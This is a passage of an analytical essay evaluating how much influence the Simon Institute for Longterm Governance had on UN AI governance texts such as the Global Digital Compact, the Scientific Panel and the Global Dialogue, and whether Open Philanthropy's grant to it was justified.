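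Through its workshops, the institute was helping diplomats negotiate the design of the Panel and the Dialogue while also recommending how states should design them. Experts often do both, and delegates can discount advice from someone with a known position. But doing both makes it harder to describe the institute purely as a neutral facilitator, as its San Francisco event page did.

On the same page, the institute also argued that "the West" needed a way to keep "authoritarian AI capabilities in check", that export controls helped with this, and that better diplomacy would serve the American government's objectives too. This was a sensible pitch to a San Francisco audience that wanted to hear why talking to China was worthwhile, but a Chinese diplomat who read it might reasonably doubt the institute's neutrality.

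### The first Global Dialogue

Any such doubts did not prevent the institute from working with a leading Chinese university. On 6 July 2026, the opening day of the first Global Dialogue, the institute and Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) hosted an official side event on scientific collaboration and AI safety. I-AIIG (2026) reports that nearly 200 people attended from governments, international organisations, universities, companies and civil society. This was about seven times the average attendance in the institute's first year, but the event had two hosts and 18 partner organisations, so it is unclear how many people the institute itself drew.

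The speakers in the discussion of how science should inform the UN included Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the Scientific Panel; Song Haitao, another of its members; and Renata Dwan, who directs the institute's work on technology diplomacy. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued that AI development should stay within a "safe envelope" of internationally agreed limits on how systems behave. Xue Lan, the dean of I-AIIG, called for "safe zones" in which researchers from rival countries could work together on subjects such as AI safety, and objected to excluding scientists because of their nationality.

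The institute had a smaller role at AI for Good, a UN-backed conference in Geneva that summer. The State of Geneva's *AI diplomacy* (2026) lists Julia Chen, a researcher at the institute, for an hour-long discussion at the canton's stand with speakers from the Swiss foreign ministry and a mediation organisation.

Both events probably took place after the two-year grant had ended. Open Philanthropy's money may still have paid for some of the preparation, and the contacts needed for a meeting of this size take years to build. The side event only partly met the institute's aim of involving both leading AI powers. Shen Jian, China's deputy permanent representative in Geneva, spoke at it, but I-AIIG's account names no American official.

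## How much influence the institute had

Evidence of the institute's influence can be divided into four levels. The first is activity, such as running courses and commenting on drafts, which an organisation can do for years without changing anything a government does. The second is access, meaning that diplomats and officials gave the institute their time. The third is a change in a text, meaning that a UN document reads differently because of the institute. The fourth is a change in state behaviour, meaning that a government then acts differently. The institute can reduce catastrophic risk only if its work eventually leads to such a change in behaviour.

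There is plenty of evidence that the institute was active, and fairly good evidence that it had access to the UN. UNDRR worked with it on two reports, and the Panel's co-chair Maria Ressa spoke at the institute's side event in July 2026. The institute says the Secretary-General's office asked it in 2022 to contribute to *Our Common Agenda*. Digital Watch adds that the institute privately supports individual policy actors. But some kinds of access to the UN are easy to get. SebastianSchmidt noted that anyone could contribute to the Global Digital Compact, and that hundreds did, from China and Microsoft to "seemingly random private individuals".

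No public evidence shows that a government changed a law, a budget or a negotiating position because of the institute. Readers can therefore assess its influence only by comparing the texts, which are public.

### The 2023 recommendations and the adopted Compact

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance made four separate requests in its early 2023 submission, which makes the submission a convenient test of its influence. States adopted the UN's Compact about a year and a half later.

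| Request in 2023 | Closest text in the adopted Compact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scholarships for experts from poorer countries, and AI forecasters at the UN | Partnerships on AI training and access to computing power | Weakened |
| An international forum for AI auditors | A call for technology companies to commit to "auditable public reports" | Absent |
| Public sharing of AI incidents, and whistleblowing rights | Channels for users to report breaches of social media platforms' policies | Absent |
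| Safety standards that are compatible but need not be uniform | A call for standards bodies to develop "interoperable" AI standards that uphold safety | Present |

The two requests that were left out would have done the most to reveal which AI systems were dangerous. The line about auditable reports applies to technology companies in general and does not set up a forum for people who audit AI models.

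The request on standards is the closest match. In the zero draft of April 2024, the UN text called for the "harmonization" of AI standards. By September the word was "interoperable", which the institute had used in 2023 when it argued that standards could respect different national values. The change is consistent with the institute having persuaded someone, but it might well have happened anyway. "Interoperable" is a popular word in digital diplomacy and also appears in the Compact's passages on data and skills, and governments that dislike common rules have their own reasons to prefer compatible ones.

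Another edit went against the institute's submission, which had stressed interpretability. The zero draft listed "explainable" among the qualities of trustworthy AI, but the word does not appear in the principles or the AI section of the adopted Compact.

The submission also did not ask for a scientific panel or a global dialogue, the Compact's main AI institutions. It mentioned a UN board of AI experts in passing, but did not say what the board should do. The institute later worked on the design of the panel and the dialogue, but the submission is not evidence that either was its idea.

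### Advice in 2024 and 2025

The Panel and the Dialogue were already in the text when the institute responded to the zero draft in April 2024. The institute identified four gaps in the draft, and later drafts did little to fill them.

The institute wanted states to distinguish narrow AI from advanced AI. The UN's first revision, from May 2024, widened the Panel's subject to "AI and Emerging Technologies". The adopted text returned to AI alone but did not draw the distinction. Neither version sets red lines or credits the Global South for its part in the AI supply chain, and both discuss developing countries mainly as places that need training and computing power.

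The institute had also asked where governments would make decisions about AI. States became more cautious on this question as they negotiated. The zero draft recognised the "central" role of the UN in supporting AI governance, the first revision called the role "vital", and the adopted Compact called it "important".

The institute had praised the zero draft's ambition, but later versions were less ambitious too. Under the zero draft, the Panel would have reported every six months and given early warning where necessary, and the UN would have set up an AI fund with a target of $100 million. The first revision dropped the six-monthly schedule and the early warning. In the final text, states only asked the Secretary-General to develop options for voluntary financing.

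Most of this is probably failure, though the comparison may be too harsh in two ways. Schmidt called his own summary of the response "imperfect", so smaller requests that he left out may have done better. The institute may also have helped to prevent worse losses. The first revision replaced the Dialogue with a "contact group" of government experts, but by September states had restored a Dialogue open to all stakeholders. Nobody outside the talks can tell whether the institute was among those who argued for this, and successfully defending an existing proposal leaves very little trace in a text.

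The institute stated its 2025 aims most clearly in public on its San Francisco event page, which gave as a priority a fast, evidence-based Panel with American and Chinese backing. Resolution 79/325 partly met these aims. The Panel can issue thematic briefs between its annual reports, which helps with speed, and it presents its findings at the Dialogue, which an evidence-based discussion requires. But the United States did not back the Panel, and voted against the appointment of its members, which the General Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2 in February 2026.

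Almost anyone who advised on the Panel would have shared these broad aims, so even a perfect match would be little evidence of the institute's influence. The institute's detailed recommendations would allow a better test. The UN timetable lists revisions of the zero draft on 15 May and 4 June 2025, and the General Assembly text had reached a fourth revision by 17 July. If an unusual phrase that only the institute had proposed appeared in the next draft, that would be decent evidence of influence.

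### Who else could have caused the same result

The obvious alternative explanation is the influence of the UN AI Advisory Body, which proposed both institutions. In an article in The Asset, members of the body said they were pleased that the Compact took up several of their recommendations, including the Panel.

Governments then controlled the negotiation. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) describes how Costa Rica and Spain led an "arduous" process to settle the terms. They started from what other governments told them. The UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) consolidates points from two consultations with member states, and the organisers also consulted outside groups on 18 February.

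The institute was one of many such groups, and they wanted different things:

- The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended one advisory council for industry and another for civil society.
- Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested a design based on lessons from nuclear proliferation, civil aviation and climate change.
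- CCIA (2025), a trade association for technology companies, thought the Advisory Body a "useful blueprint" for the Panel but wanted more experts with "pro-innovation" views.
- ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025) put the views of a coalition to the Costa Rican and Spanish ambassadors, two days after they had met stakeholders to discuss the zero draft.

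The Compact had attracted similar attention. The Future of Life Institute, an American group concerned with extreme risks, gathered 41 people from 25 organisations for its submission on AI.

When several groups ask for an independent panel and states create one, each group can truthfully report that it got what it asked for. The institute may still have contributed, since a delegate who hears the same point from Oxford, a civil society coalition and a trusted contact in Geneva may be more likely to act on it than one who hears it once. But the text alone cannot show how much of the credit belongs to the institute. Working that out would require testimony from delegates, or private drafts with the institute's comments on them.

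### What the institute claimed for its first year

The most specific impact claims come from a review that the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance published in April 2022, two years before the grant. Most concern access. The best-known claim concerns a biosecurity dinner, which a grantmaker valued at about $50,000, seven to eight times its cost. The institute described its estimates of what would have happened without it as "at best, educated guesses" and asked readers not to place much confidence in them.

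That warning was appropriate. The institute wrote that the Oxford researchers would have been "less likely" to get an inside view of diplomacy without its help, and a commenter asked how much less likely. If the researchers had an even chance of arranging something similar themselves, the dinner's counterfactual value would fall to $25,000, which would still be well worth the cost, but mainly for the researchers.

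A workshop from the same year looks more important in hindsight. A researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk approached the institute, and together they designed a two-day online event for about 30 researchers and policy officials. The institute reported that, as a result, UNDRR and the International Science Council had said they wanted to understand global catastrophic risks better. The same commenter called this "extremely non-committal" and asked what it would lead to.

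The workshop seems to have led to *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a UN report that staff from both organisations co-wrote with the institute in 2023. The institute paid for some of the research, but the Cambridge centre had the original idea for the workshop, so they share the credit. The report is still the best public example of the institute's contacts leading to a UN document, and it is better evidence against the commenter's doubt than anything in the 2022 review could be. What governments did with the report is much less clear.

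The review also reported disappointments. Two journals rejected papers by the institute's staff, while a third accepted one. A pandemic exercise for diplomats was hard to run because it took several hours and many diplomats would have needed security clearance. The pandemic itself pushed most events online.

The institute promised two further assessments: a more systematic study of its impact in the third quarter of 2022, and an evaluation of its UN work after the Summit of the Future. The summit took place in September 2024, so the evaluation would cover the early months of Open Philanthropy's grant. The evaluation would be especially useful if it included requests that states had rejected.

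### Outside judgments and the case for hits

Few outsiders have publicly assessed the institute. *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, by the researcher Nuño Sempere (2021), includes an entry on it written only three months after its launch. Sempere called the entry "brief and cursory" and said its reasoning would apply to any new organisation. He also warned readers against using his evaluations for real decisions.

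Sempere guessed that a few new longtermist organisations achieve far more than all the others. Any new organisation might be one of those few, so its expected value starts high. It usually drops sharply once funders learn more about the organisation, which he thought might take about two years. On this view, funders should support many new organisations and then stop funding most of them. He tentatively concluded that supporting the institute for its first two years seemed valuable.

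This is a version of hits-based giving, which Open Philanthropy has long favoured. The approach accepts many failures for a few large successes. Suppose a funder gives $500,000 to each of 20 organisations, or $10 million in total. If one does $50 million worth of good and the other 19 achieve nothing, the benefit is still five times what the funder spent.

The argument supports the institute's early funding better than it supports Open Philanthropy's grant. By April 2024 the institute was three years old, and Sempere's two-year trial was over. A funder following his advice would by then have wanted evidence that this was one of the rare successes. He acknowledged that longtermist funders have to rely on much less certain signs than the revenue and user growth that Silicon Valley investors can look at. Workshop attendance and a senior UN speaker at a side event are two such signs.

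The other substantial judgment is a forum comment from 2022. It came from a pseudonymous account, but Seifert addressed the reply to "Nuño", so Sempere probably wrote it and the two assessments are probably not independent. The commenter doubted the UN's relevance and asked whether the Cambridge workshop would have happened without the institute, but still thought that a grant made "a lot of sense from a hits-based perspective".

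In a later comment, the same person regretted the tone of their criticism, saying they had shown too little respect for the difficulty of running an organisation and had set a standard that was "in some sense inhuman". They still did not think they had been exactly wrong.

If the grant raised the probability of some outcome by one percentage point, that outcome had to be worth at least $146 million for the grant to break even. A Panel warning that allowed governments to prevent a catastrophe would be worth vastly more than that, but a somewhat better paragraph in a resolution probably would not be worth that much. The hits argument for the grant therefore depends heavily on whether the new UN bodies can affect what governments and companies do.

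### Whether the Panel and the Dialogue matter

According to IISD (2026), the Panel warned in its first report that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI and its capabilities. The Panel presented its findings to governments at the first Dialogue in July 2026. The warning is close to what the institute has been telling diplomats for years, but the agreement is poor evidence of the institute's influence. Yoshua Bengio, one of the Panel's co-chairs, was already well known for his concern about AI risk, and many other experts share it.

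The warning may still be useful. A small country without AI specialists can cite a report from a Panel that the General Assembly appointed, which is easier to defend at home than a think tank's briefing. No one knows whether any government will change its policy because of the report, and five months is too short to expect much.

Reactions to the Dialogue were mixed. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a proposal from Geneva for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing initiatives without creating a global regulator. Smaller coalitions of states could then move ahead on shared priorities when the full membership could not agree. This seems a realistic but modest role for the UN, since coordination helps only if the coalitions act. Geneva Graduate Institute (2026) published the complaint that the forum, though inclusive, had left industry and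 citizens "outside the room". That would mean the people who decide how to build and release frontier AI were largely missing.

Before the meeting, Tech Policy Press's *The Three Temptations Facing the UN's First Global AI Dialogue in Geneva* warned that a Dialogue that avoided security would be largely irrelevant. The article's examples included military uses, the security of frontier models and supply chains. States had already excluded military AI when they wrote the Dialogue's terms. They can still discuss the security of civilian models, which may matter more for the risks that concern the institute.

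The American position is a bigger problem. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) discusses the Geneva meeting alongside a G7 summit at Évian in France, where frontier AI executives joined the leaders of a few rich countries. All 193 member states can take part at the UN, but the United States, which is home to several of the leading AI companies, voted against the Panel's membership. The 2022 commenter suggested the world might be in a decent position if the United States, China and perhaps Britain simply agreed not to do anything too reckless with AI.

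That is a strong argument against expecting the UN to control frontier AI, but a weaker one against working there at all. An agreement between a few powers would still need a shared account of the dangers, and other countries would want a way to check that it protected them. The Panel could help with both, but it would be much easier if the United States took part, and a think tank in Geneva has little power to make that happen.
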